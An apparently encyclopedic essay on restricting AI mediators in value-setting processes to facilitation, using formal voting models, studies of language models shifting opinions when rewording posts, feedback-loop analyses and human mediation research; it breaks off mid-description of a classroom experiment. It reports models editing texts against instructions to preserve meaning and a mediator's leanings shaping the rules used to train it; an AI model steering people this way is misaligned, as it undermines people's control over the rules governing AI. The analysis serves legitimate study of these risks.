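# Restricting AI mediators to facilitation rather than drafting or judging

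## The jobs a model can do when people set rules for AI

Developers of AI assistants write documents that set out how an assistant should behave, and use them to train or instruct the model. A long document of this kind is often called a constitution. In a value-setting process, people decide what values or rules an AI system should follow. These people may be a random sample of citizens, the users of a product or the patients of a hospital. They produce a lot of text, often in more than one language, and organisers can place a language model between them to handle it. Such a model is an AI mediator, whatever its job, from translating comments to choosing the final text.

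Using a model to help set rules for AI is partly circular, because the model gains some influence over the rules for models. One proposed remedy is to restrict the mediator to facilitation. The model may prompt people, share out turns, clarify and translate, but people write and choose the rule. Whether this restriction is worthwhile depends on how much influence each job gives the model, and on how much organisers lose by writing and choosing the rule without one.

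Suppose 200 people have to decide how an assistant should answer questions about assisted dying. Some want it to explain the law and the procedure to any adult who asks. Others want it to mention palliative care first, and a few want it to decline. They speak four languages and meet online in small groups over three weekends. At the end they vote on a rule of about a page, and the developer has promised to train the next version of the assistant on it. A model could help at every step of this process.

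*MedConstBench* (2026) tests how constitutions affect models' answers in medicine. It puts the same medical-ethics questions to each model under four conditions, one with no constitution and three with constitutions that differ in emphasis. A panel of judge models then scores every answer on twelve criteria, which cover the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. A language model can therefore also be used after the vote, to grade whether the new assistant behaves well.

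### Six jobs

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who can still change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | One person's words, or a shared text | The same content in another language | Anyone who reads both languages and compares |
| Clarifying | One person's comment | A clearer version, or a question that prompts one | That person, before posting it |
| Running the discussion | The conversation as it happens | Prompts, turns, time limits, changes of topic | The group, if it can ignore or overrule the model |
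| Grouping and summarising | Many people's comments | Themes or opinion groups, with short descriptions | Anyone with the time to go back to the comments |
| Drafting | Comments, summaries, criticisms of earlier drafts | A statement or rule for participants to endorse | Participants, if they may amend it and not only accept or refuse |
| Judging | Several candidate rules, plus evidence of people's views | Scores, a ranking or a single winner | Anyone who can see the losing candidates and reopen the choice |

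Translating and clarifying are often the most innocent of these jobs. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that builds tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. One model marks expressions in an official sentence that readers may find hard, such as "life expectancy at birth", and a larger model rewrites the sentence in plain words. Sharoff also suggests that models could turn personal stories into structured arguments, since official forums tend to favour formal reasoning. This use needs more care. A participant's account of her father's last month might support easier access to information about assisted dying, better hospices, or both. A model that turns the story into an argument has to choose which of these to argue for, and she may accept the result because it reads better than what she wrote.

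Drafting and judging are the jobs closest to the final rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that the Habermas Machine, an experimental mediator, gives them to separate components. One writes candidate statements, and the other predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predictions in a simulated election. This is appealing in the assisted-dying case because few people will read thirty versions of a one-page rule with care. But both jobs carry agenda-setting power, the power to decide which options people get to vote on. If no draft contains the clause about palliative care, or if the ranking drops every draft that does, the 200 people never vote on it.

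### How the process becomes circular

Circularity means that a model's existing leanings help shape the rules that developers then use to train or govern the model or its successors.

Models lean strongly to one side on many contentious issues. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models with neutrally worded questions about such issues in the United States. With no arguments in the prompt, the answers fell at least 95 per cent on one side in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. All the models supported the view that AI is beneficial for society in every trial, which is an awkward default for a mediator in a debate about what AI may do. When the researchers added arguments to the prompt, the models changed their stance on many issues. This is somewhat reassuring, because a mediator given 200 people's comments may follow them instead of its default.

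A model may not follow its instructions closely, though. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, and instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved existing posts, it shifted the opinion they expressed on every topic, towards "in favour" on all except atheism. Models from other families mostly shifted opinion in similar directions. Organisers can't rely on asking a candidate mediator for its opinions to screen it, because the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the shift it produced was only moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view yet tended to edit posts the other way. The size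 of the effect may not carry over to other settings, since these were short social-media texts and assisted dying was not among the topics, but organisers of a value-setting process should still worry about a model shifting opinions as it edits.

A model's leaning can also affect the rule by changing what participants think. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compares models set up with a deontological outlook, which judges acts by duties, and a utilitarian one, which judges them by their consequences. For one of the policies it measures, legalising euthanasia and physician-assisted dying, the deontological model lowered agreement by an estimated 0.22 points (interval 0.01 to 0.49) through its effect on people's moral inclinations. The utilitarian model's estimated effect was an increase of 0.10 points, with an interval that included zero. These effects are small and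 uncertain, and they come from models that researchers deliberately programmed. Still, a group whose views have shifted in this way will sincerely endorse the resulting rule, and checking the text against their comments will not reveal the cause.

The developer then trains the new assistant on the rule. If the group meets again a year later to revise the rule, and the new assistant or a closely related model mediates, the earlier leaning returns with the authority of a public vote.

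Something similar has already happened with Perspective API, Google's much simpler tool for scoring how toxic a text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how researchers used its scores both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. When the tool wrongly marked a community's ordinary speech as toxic, filtering removed that speech from the training data, and the same tool then gave good scores to models that avoided it, so neither step revealed the error.

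*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop of this kind mathematically. N − 1 people and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private, noisy measurements. The language model learns from everyone's reported beliefs and broadcasts the combined result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own reports, so they count their own beliefs twice. The language model then learns from the inflated beliefs and the cycle repeats. Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the language model's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of that is zero, and in simulations the group settled confidently on a wrong value.

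For 200 people and one language model, weights of a little over 0.07 each are enough to cross the threshold. This result fits the assisted-dying case only loosely, because nobody can measure the correct rule, the 200 people talk to one another while those in the formal model do not, and a rule that people revise once a year passes round the loop very few times. The double counting still applies, though. A developer who treats the group's approval as independent confirmation of the model's values overlooks the fact that the model helped to write the text.

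### Why ordinary error is different

A mediator that confuses "hospice" with "hospital" can do damage, but such mistakes need not all shift comments in the same direction, and over many comments their effects tend to cancel out. Suppose a model rewrites all 200 comments and moves each one at random along the scale from 0 to 1, typically by 0.10. The average then moves by about 0.10/√200, or 0.007. If the model also moves every comment 0.05 towards "in favour", the average moves by about 0.05, roughly seven times as far, and adding participants does not reduce this shift. This constant shift is directional bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate it by averaging the change in score while allowing for the writer's original stance and for differences between texts and prompts.

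Some errors fall between the two. If the model translates one of the four languages badly, the speakers of that language lose influence every time, whatever they think about assisted dying. This is unfair but not circular unless the rule then reflects the model's poor understanding of those speakers and the developer trains the next model on it. A human note-taker with strong opinions can also steer a meeting, but nobody uses the minutes to train the next note-taker.

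### Four tests for comparing the jobs

The jobs differ in how much the model's output can change the result. In a process with 200 participants, a mistranslated comment affects one person's input, while a draft can become the rule itself. The stage at which the output is used matters as much as the size of the change, because people have fewer chances to correct later outputs.

One test of a job is whether the model would push everyone in the same direction. A single model working with twenty groups brings the same biases to all of them, whereas some of the biases of twenty human facilitators would offset one another. Using several models would help less than it seems if different model families push in similar directions, as they did with the edited posts. A push that affects only some participants raises a separate problem of equality, and a job can have both problems.

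Whether participants can notice it depends on the model's job. When a model rewrites comments, the person who wrote one can compare it with the rewrite, at least in a language they read, but nobody compares the other 199. In a simulated election, the losing candidates may never appear, so participants would have nothing to notice.

Participants also need to be able to undo what the model did, because noticing it is not enough if the discussion has moved on or the vote has closed. Organisers can make most jobs easier to reverse, for example by keeping the original comments next to the translations or publishing the drafts that the ranking rejected. But if the model changes the subject and the group never discusses a topic as a result, organisers cannot easily restore it.

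### Two published ways of dividing the work

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes Democratic Commons, a research project with teams from Sciences Po and Sorbonne University in Paris. The project gives AI five roles: moderation, which decides whether a contribution is acceptable; translation; summarisation; writing assistance; and facilitation, which keeps a debate civil and constructive. For each role it lists questions about bias, such as whether the moderator is more severe on certain ideas, whether the summary gives them less space, and whether the facilitator intervenes on them more often. These questions are good ones, but they mostly concern equal treatment and do not cover how far a bias can influence the final decision.

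*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (Wang and Dow, 2026) instead sorts the AI's roles by authority. It covers focus groups, which are small moderated discussions that designers use to learn about people's experiences. In its Role × Modality scheme, the AI may be a backstage tool that only the human moderator sees, a visible co-host, or a host that controls turns and topics. Each role can use text, voice or an embodied figure such as an avatar, which makes nine combinations. The same function can have different effects in different combinations. For example, a recap in the moderator's side panel is a memory aid, but if a co-host posts it to everyone, it can become an "official" framing that anchors what the group treats as important. Even the backstage tool influences the discussion, because its suggested follow-up questions draw attention to some themes and away from others. Wang and Dow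 infer these risks from earlier research on meetings and interviews and have not tested the nine combinations against each other.

The two schemes are more useful together than apart. Under the Democratic Commons list, a text reminder that a quiet member has not spoken and a voice model that decides when the group has finished discussing palliative care are both facilitation. Role × Modality separates them, which matters because the voice model could remove a clause from the final rule without drafting any text. However, neither scheme has a role for drafting the common text or ranking the candidates. Moderation in the Democratic Commons list comes closest, because a model that rejects a comment is judging a candidate if participants' comments are also the statements on the ballot.

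### Where the borders blur

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* sorts 50 real cases into nine uses and warns that the categories overlap. In a value-setting process, this overlap can determine whether a restriction on the model has any effect. Suppose the model summarises the second weekend's discussion as "Most participants agree that the assistant should explain the law when an adult asks." This is a record that participants can check against what people said. If the organisers then put the same sentence to the vote, they are using it as a draft written by the model.

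Ranking has the same ambiguity. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) distinguish AI that finds consensus among statements people have written from AI that generates consensus statements. They accept systems that rank people's statements by how much agreement they attract across opposing groups. If the system counts votes people actually cast, the model judges very little. If it predicts missing votes, the model does some of the judging, though the screen may look identical. A sensible restriction therefore has to depend on whether people vote on the model's words and whether its scores remove options from their view, both of which a ban on features called "drafting" or "ranking" would miss.

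### The proposal and its two claims

Enríquez and colleagues offer the fullest version of the proposal. They want AI to prompt reflection, translate, moderate, and cluster and summarise contributions, but never to make judgments or draw conclusions for participants. When a model does produce text, they want people to validate it, to get several options rather than a single recommendation, and to be able to decline the help. They write about democratic deliberation in general and call their position normative, and they do not argue that such systems already work reliably. If the 200 followed this proposal, the model could help with everything up to and including the summary, and people would then write the rule and choose between versions.

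Restricting an AI mediator to facilitation is worthwhile only if two claims hold. The first is that the permitted jobs carry less circularity than drafting and judging. This is false if a model that only asks questions, edits comments or sorts them into themes can change the final rule about as much as one that writes it, which seems most likely when the model groups and summarises comments. The second is that the permitted jobs keep most of the benefit of using a mediator. This is false if organisers benefit mainly from the model's skill at finding words that opposed people will both accept, because the restriction prevents them from using that skill.

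## Formal models of how far each job can move the result

In this model, the assisted-dying rule is a point on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the assistant declines to discuss the subject, and at 1 it explains the law and the procedure to any adult who asks. Each of the 200 participants has a preferred point on the scale and, given two versions of the rule, votes for the nearer one. The median preference is 0.5, with as many participants on one side as on the other. If the group adopts nothing, the developer keeps its present rule, which is at 0.8.

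On a single scale like this, the version at 0.5 beats every other version in a majority vote. Against a version at 0.7, for example, the median participant and everyone below them vote for 0.5. The distance between 0.5 and the final rule is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a mediator has moved the result.

### A draft that people can only accept or refuse

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the power of a sole drafter in local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters accept or refuse it. If they refuse, spending reverts to a level usually set by law. The official wants the largest possible budget, knows every voter's preferences and faces a single vote.

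Now suppose a language model drafts a rule at some point x below 0.8, and the group votes on it against the present rule. The halfway point between the two is (x + 0.8)/2, and everyone below it prefers the draft. The draft wins if the median participant is at or below the halfway point:

0.5 ≤ (x + 0.8)/2, so x ≥ 0.2.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes, so a sole drafter can pass anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The median participant is as unhappy with 0.2 as with the present rule, which is equally far from their preference on the other side.

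A language model can have this effect without planning to. If its leanings lead it to write a rule at 0.3, the draft passes and the organisers can report majority support, because the vote only stops drafts that the median participant likes less than the current rule.

The width of this range depends on the fall-back. If the present rule were at 0.55, the drafter could pass only drafts between 0.45 and 0.55, while a present rule at 0.95 would allow anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters can be better off if the official may impose some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. Similarly, an organiser who tells the 200 to agree on something or get no rule at all gives the drafter more room.

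Their article is theoretical but describes a possible test. School districts in Oregon could levy a certain amount without a vote. This amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916, so it varied between districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs. If the model is right, districts with a low base should spend more, other things being equal.

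The drafter loses this power if people may propose amendments. Somebody can propose 0.5, which beats whatever the model wrote, so the result returns to 0.5. Legislatures make the same distinction between closed and open rules. Under a closed rule, as *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) defines it, the legislature accepts a committee's proposal or keeps the status quo, while under an open rule it may enact any policy. The paper favours the closed rule, provided that the legislature can commit in advance to how likely it is to veto each possible proposal. It is hard to see how 200 people voting individually could make such a commitment.

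Amendments also have a drawback. Romer and Rosenthal point out that open competition between proposals can cycle without producing a decision, whereas a controlled agenda always produces one and takes less effort. The case for a model that drafts rests partly on saving this effort. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models AI mediators whose compromises compete with a fixed status quo, and finds that language models combined with a distance-based method bring agents together faster than simpler mediators do. It leaves mediator bias and voters who misreport their preferences to future work.

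### When the rule has several parts

A one-page rule settles more than one question, which may include how much the assistant explains, how early it mentions palliative care and what it does when a user seems distressed. If people's preferences differ on two or more such questions, there is almost never a version that beats every other in a majority vote. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any version to almost any other, even one that everybody likes less than the first.

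Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Three people rank four options:

| Person | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Suppose the current rule is Z. The drafter proposes Y, and persons 2 and 3 vote for it. The drafter then proposes X, which persons 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which persons 1 and 3 prefer to X. Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and the group ends up with W even though all three members prefer Z to W.

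Voters who look ahead can prevent this to some extent if the drafter has to announce the whole series of proposals in advance, but Ali and colleagues show that foresight does not prevent it if the drafter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In the example, voters with three rounds ahead of them know that rejecting Y will lead to X and accepting it will lead to W. Persons 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y. The drafter has this power only if, for every option other than the drafter's favourite, there is another that both the drafter and a majority prefer. When options vary along continuous scales, this condition is almost always met with three or more scales and usually not met with one or two.

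It also requires a known last round. According to earlier work discussed by Ali and colleagues, a drafter has much less power if the group can go on reconsidering forever. A process that ends after three weekends has a known last round. Organisers could instead reduce the number of dimensions by putting the palliative care clause to a separate vote.

McKelvey's theorem is best read as an upper limit on how far a drafter can move the result. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that the drafter needs full knowledge of everyone's preferences, voters who will switch for the slightest improvement, and an unlimited number of votes. They also show that the route away from the centre of opinion is often impractically long, or swings wildly from one extreme to another. Its length depends on how close the group is to having a version that no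 other can beat. If the group is close, plausible agendas end near the centre. The Habermas Machine's original experiments had two rounds of drafts and votes, which gives a drafter very few steps by comparison.

A final vote between the drafter's version and the original rule is a protection that is easy to add. Feld and colleagues show that it limits the drafter to versions that beat the original rule directly, whatever happened in between. In the three-person example, all three people would vote to restore Z.

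### A judge that can only pick what people wrote

Suppose participants have written four versions of the rule, at 0.3, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.7 on the single scale. If they choose by majority, 0.5 wins. A model that chooses for them could pick 0.3, but it couldn't pick 0.2, because nobody wrote a version at 0.2.

Suppose instead that the model writes these same four versions and people choose. They choose 0.5, even if the model leans towards 0.3. The model can bring the result down to 0.3 only by leaving out every version closer to 0.5 than that. A model that both writes and chooses is not limited by the versions people write or by the choice they make.

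| Who writes and who chooses | Result without a further vote | Result after a yes-or-no vote against 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| People write the four, people choose | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model writes the four, people choose | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People write the four, model chooses | 0.3, 0.45, 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Model writes and chooses | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0.2 to 0.8 |

A final human vote limits a model that both drafts and judges, but not one that only judges, because voters prefer all four versions to the present rule. The vote would limit the judge only if someone had written an extreme version, say at 0.1, and the model had picked it. Letting people see and vote on the full list would bring the result back to 0.5. A shortlist is a partial remedy. If the model shortlists the versions at 0.3 and 0.45, people will choose 0.45.

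When the candidate texts vary widely, a model has more power over the result by choosing among them than by writing one, but when there is only one text, it has more power by writing it.

Choosing among human-written candidates can also keep a model's small errors from changing the result. Suppose the model predicts how people would vote and in effect picks the version nearest to its estimate of the median. It will pick 0.5 for any estimate between 0.475 and 0.6, and will pick 0.3 only if it underestimates the median by more than 0.125. A drafter with the same wrong estimate would write the error into the rule. This protection is weaker where candidates are close together, but then a wrong choice also matters less.

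### Rewording as an invisible neighbour

The models so far assume that people's preferences stay fixed. An AI that rewords comments can change those preferences, because participants respond to what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse this effect by extending the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread that researchers have checked against experiments with human groups.

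Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1 and holds the opinion xᵢ(t) after t steps of discussion. Everyone's stubbornness is λ, the weight they keep on their starting opinion. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to other people's opinions as they appear after the AI has edited them. Wᵢⱼ is the share of this attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The AI turns an opinion x into

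f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν.

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the opinion it would leave unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. If m is 0.9, every edit moves the text a tenth of the way towards ν. A person's next opinion is

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Substituting f and separating the terms gives

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + m(1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + (1 − m)(1 − λ)ν.

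The last term is the same for everyone and never changes, as if each person had one more neighbour whose opinion is always ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this an "invisible neighbour".

To find the effect on the group, let x̄ be the average starting opinion, and assume that everyone receives as much attention in total as they give. Without the AI, the average then stays at x̄. With it, the average settles at the value A that satisfies

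A = λx̄ + (1 − λ)[mA + (1 − m)ν].

Solving for A and subtracting x̄ gives the total shift:

A − x̄ = (1 − m)(ν − x̄) × (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

The first part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄), is the one-off bias, which is how much the average would move if the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once and nobody reacted. The second part is the amplification factor, which arises because people respond to edited texts and then write texts that the AI edits again.

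In a group with an average opinion of 0.4 and stubbornness λ = 0.3, an AI with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8 has a one-off bias of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 1.89, so the average eventually moves by about 0.076. The shift is 0.028 after one step and 0.057 after three. The first step's shift is smaller than the one-off bias because people keep part of their own view.

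The amplification factor exceeds 1 when m(1 − λ) > λ, which is impossible if people put at least half the weight on their own starting opinion. The same AI moves the group by 0.016 when λ = 0.7 and by 0.19 when λ = 0.1. Light edits have a larger amplification factor than heavy ones, although heavy edits move the group further in total. Checking how much a model changes a typical comment will therefore understate the eventual effect by the largest factor when the edits are light enough to seem harmless.

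The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that the AI edits every text. To relax these assumptions, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They estimated the edits from measurements of Gemma 3 12B on real posts, and let only some users adopt the AI. When 60 per cent adopted it, the average opinion on abortion always moved towards the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

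The figure of 8.9 is a ratio, so 8.9 times a very small bias can still be small. The simulations also ran for 100 steps, while a group that meets over three weekends may exchange far fewer rounds of comments. Both the formula and the simulations treat an opinion as one number and assume that people take the edited text as the writer's real view. Participants who can see the original next to the edit, or who talk face to face, can learn the writer's view without relying on the edited text.

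### What happens over repeated rounds

The developer trains the next assistant on the rule, and that assistant may mediate the next revision. The following small model is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Let h be the rule people would choose unaided, a the mediator's leaning and w the mediator's weight in the outcome, from 0 to 1. The rule is

r = (1 − w)h + wa.

Training is imperfect, so the next model's leaning differs from the rule by a constant error b:

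a = r + b.

If this continues until nothing changes between rounds, both equations hold at once. Substituting the second into the first gives r = h + wb/(1 − w), so the long-run error in the rule is wb/(1 − w).

| Mediator's weight w | Long-run error in the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11b |
| 0.5 | b |
| 0.9 | 9b |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the long-run error by nine, but the error builds up slowly. If the first mediator's leaning is b away from what people want, the rule is off by 0.9b after the first round and 1.7b after the second, and it takes seven rounds to pass half of the long-run error of 9b. With one revision a year, organisers would have time to notice if they still had an independent record of what people want.

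The long-run error depends heavily on b having a constant direction. If the training error were random in each round, with a typical size of b, the rule's typical long-run error at w = 0.9 would be about 2b instead of 9b.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved an upper bound on the bias of models that developers retrain on a mixture of human and model-made examples. If a share w of each round's new examples comes from the model, and training adds a bias of at most δ, then the model's total bias never exceeds δ/(1 − w). The new model's long-run error in the illustration, b/(1 − w), has the same form. The bound relies on a steady supply of examples that the model has not influenced.

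They also show where a constant error could come from. A dataset might contain pictures of health workers who could equally well be nurses or doctors, with twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses, and the next dataset will contain even more nurses. A classifier that labels two-thirds of them as nurses keeps the ratio the same. A mediator that always writes down the most common view would likewise leave out the view of a one-third minority, even if it favoured neither side of the issue.

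The illustration keeps w and b constant, ignores developers and critics who might step in, and, most importantly, treats h as fixed. The formal model by Qiu and colleagues lets people's beliefs change. They also used a small language model to simulate 100 people consulting an "expert" that only aggregated those people's own beliefs. In one run, opinions started in two separate clusters and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. Data from real chatbot use are more mixed, as the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new GPT releases but rose in other cases. If h drifts towards the mediator, wb/(1 − w) understates the problem, and nobody can measure the error by asking people what they now want.

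### The order the models predict

In a single round without amendments, a model that both writes and chooses the rule, with no human vote, can put it anywhere. A model that is the sole drafter but faces a yes-or-no vote can move the rule 0.3 away from the median, and one that judges the four human-written versions can move it 0.2. A model that makes light edits moves opinion by about 0.08 in the worked example.

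Amendments change this order. If people can propose their own text and vote on all the candidates, the drafter and the judge can no longer move the result on a single scale, but the reworder still can. If the reworder's edits have shifted everyone's views by 0.076, including the median participant's, the group will amend the rule to 0.576 and reject 0.5, with everyone voting sincerely.

The difference between drafting and shifting opinions grows when the process repeats. Suppose last year's rule, at 0.6, stays in place if a new draft fails, and a sole drafter wants to move it to 0.65. The median participant prefers 0.5, so the draft fails. Only drafts between 0.4 and 0.6 can pass, so the drafter can't move the rule further from the centre year by year. A model that shifts participants' opinions moves the centre itself, so the same vote doesn't block the change. A small shift in everyone's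 opinions can therefore move the result as much as a large push that participants can vote down.

Whether it does so in practice depends on two conditions that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) sets out for people who consult AI forecasts. Different models must err in the same direction, as they mostly did with the edited posts, and people must adopt those errors, which corresponds to a low λ in the invisible-neighbour model. In the worked example, the reworder's weight in the outcome is 0.076/0.4, or about 0.19, which is near the safe end of the repeated-rounds table. A sole drafter whose text always passed would have a weight of 1 in that table.

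Summarising could move the result much further than light editing, because one summary read in place of 200 comments may keep less of each original opinion. With m = 0.5 and everything else as before, the average moves by about 0.22, which is more than the largest shift the judge can cause. Translating and clarifying fit the same formula, with a shift that depends on how faithful the model is.

None of these models fits the job of running the discussion well. The closest comparison is with the judge, because if an AI facilitator moves the group on before anyone has proposed 0.45 or 0.5, people can choose only between 0.3 and 0.7. Allowing amendments won't help if nobody thinks of the missing options.

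## What human mediators and moderators show

The proposal to restrict AI mediators to facilitation repeats an argument that lawyers have had since the 1990s about whether human mediators may offer an opinion. Political scientists have measured how much moderators change what groups decide. Their results give some evidence about running the discussion, which is the job that the formal models fit worst.

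### May a mediator give an opinion?

A mediator in a legal dispute helps the two sides settle but, unlike a judge, can't impose a result. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) classifies mediators on a grid with two axes, one of which runs from facilitative to evaluative. Facilitative mediators help the parties talk and develop their own proposals. Evaluative mediators judge when they weigh each side's case and predict what a court would decide, and draft when they recommend terms.

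The other axis is how broadly the mediator defines the problem. In a dispute over an unpaid invoice, one mediator may discuss only the sum owed, while another asks whether the two firms want to keep trading with each other. Neither mediator has expressed an opinion, but the parties may well reach different settlements.

Kovach and Love (1996), in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is an Oxymoron*, argued that a mediator who evaluates has stopped mediating. They describe a multi-million-dollar dispute between a union and a shipping company, whose general counsel came to the mediation wanting to settle. The court-appointed mediator, a federal magistrate, warned in front of both sides that the company had no chance of winning on appeal. The union stopped making concessions and the general counsel left. The company litigated for several more years, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers and won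 outright, and the result stood on appeal.

This is a single case, and it would look different if the magistrate had been right, but the argument against giving assessments doesn't depend on the forecast being wrong. An assessment nearly always favours one side, so a mediator who gives one is no longer neutral. The parties then try to win over the mediator instead of understanding each other, and the side that comes off worse may walk out. Legal standards and ethical rules also guide the decisions of judges and arbitrators, but mediators have no such standards for their opinions.

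Kovach and Love want the parties to weigh the options themselves and to get any outside assessment from experts other than the mediator. In the assisted-dying case, a doctor, a lawyer or even a separate model could comment on a draft rule while the mediator offers no opinion. *Mapping Mediation* (Kovach and Love, 1998) accepts that mixing facilitation and evaluation can be useful, provided that nobody calls it mediation. The label matters because people who believe their helper is neutral have less reason to be on their guard.

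The usual reply is that the parties want an opinion. The American Bar Association Section of Dispute Resolution's *Task Force on Improving the Quality of Mediation*, set up in 2006, held focus groups with over 200 people in the United States and Canada and collected 109 questionnaires. Every user who answered thought it helpful, in at least half of their cases, for the mediator to suggest ways of resolving the issues. Eighty-four per cent thought the same about recommending a specific settlement, and 74 per cent about putting some pressure on the parties to accept one.

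These users were very unlike a random sample of citizens. Of those who filled in questionnaires, 94 per cent were lawyers and 82 per cent had attended more than 30 mediations. The task force limits its conclusions to private civil cases in which lawyers represent the parties. An experienced lawyer can disregard a bad forecast, as the shipping company's did, but the 200 may find it harder to tell when a mediator is wrong. A court's ruling can also show that a forecast about a lawsuit was mistaken, but no court will rule on whether the assistant should have mentioned palliative care first.

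Research on what mediators achieve gives modest support to facilitation. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed this research for the same section of the ABA. According to a summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute, drawing out the parties' own suggestions and structuring the agenda are among the actions with more potential to help than to harm, both in reaching a settlement and in how the parties see the process. A mediator barred from giving opinions could still structure the agenda. Many other actions had mixed effects, and the task force warned against broad claims about which techniques are best.

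### Three styles in international crises

Evaluative mediators often draft, judge and apply pressure in the same case, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of drafting. Researchers who study international crises separate these activities better by distinguishing three kinds of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator passes messages between governments and keeps them talking. In formulation, the mediator drafts proposals. In manipulation, the mediator adds pressure or rewards, such as a threat of sanctions or a promise of aid.

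In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues compared facilitation, formulation and manipulation, using new International Crisis Behavior project data on mediation from 1918 to 2001. They looked at whether the parties reached a formal agreement, whether the mediation helped end the crisis, and whether tension fell afterwards. Manipulation had the strongest effect on formal agreement and on ending the crisis, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the long term. Formulation, the style closest to what a drafting model does, did not have the strongest effect on any of the three outcomes.

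Beardsley and colleagues explain these differences by how each style affects the bargaining. An invented example on the 0-to-1 scale for the assisted-dying rule shows how this could work. Suppose one camp will accept any rule at 0.6 or above, and the other any rule at 0.5 or below. No rule satisfies both, so a facilitator can't help them find one and a drafter can't write one. If the developer threatens to withdraw the assistant unless they agree, each camp may give up 0.1, and both can then accept anything from 0.5 to 0.6. They settle on 0.55. Once the threat has gone, both camps are unhappy with the rule and the dispute starts again. A facilitator could not have produced this agreement, but it can help camps whose limits already overlap find that overlap, and those camps will have less reason to reopen the result.

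Later findings are mostly similar. A review for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA, 2017) reports that coercive mediation produces agreements and reduces violence faster, though in some studies the peace is less durable. Facilitative mediation appears to lead to more durable agreements and more satisfied parties.

The crisis data are observational, however. Governments with the money and armies to apply pressure may get involved mainly in the hardest crises, where tension would have returned whoever mediated. Suppose the mediator's style makes no difference, and tension stays low after 60 per cent of easy crises and 20 per cent of hard ones. If four-fifths of the facilitators' crises are easy and four-fifths of the manipulators' are hard, facilitators will still succeed in 52 per cent of their crises and manipulators in only 28 per cent.

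Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between crises, but not for everything a government knows when it decides whether to step in. If governments tend to use manipulation in harder crises, this could exaggerate facilitation's advantage in reducing tension. It is less likely to explain why manipulation led to more formal agreements, since harder crises should produce fewer of them. The finding that favours facilitation is therefore the less secure of the two.

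Beardsley and colleagues advise mediators to use a balance of styles. A model restricted to facilitation can't do that, and the restriction would probably do the most harm when both sides could accept the same wording but neither can find it without help.

### A binding vote with scripted moderators

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators*, avoided the selection problem by randomly choosing which moderators would take sides. In the autumn of 2007, 107 students on an introductory politics course at Yale voted on their own coursework. The majority's decision bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. In 24 groups of four to six, they discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam.

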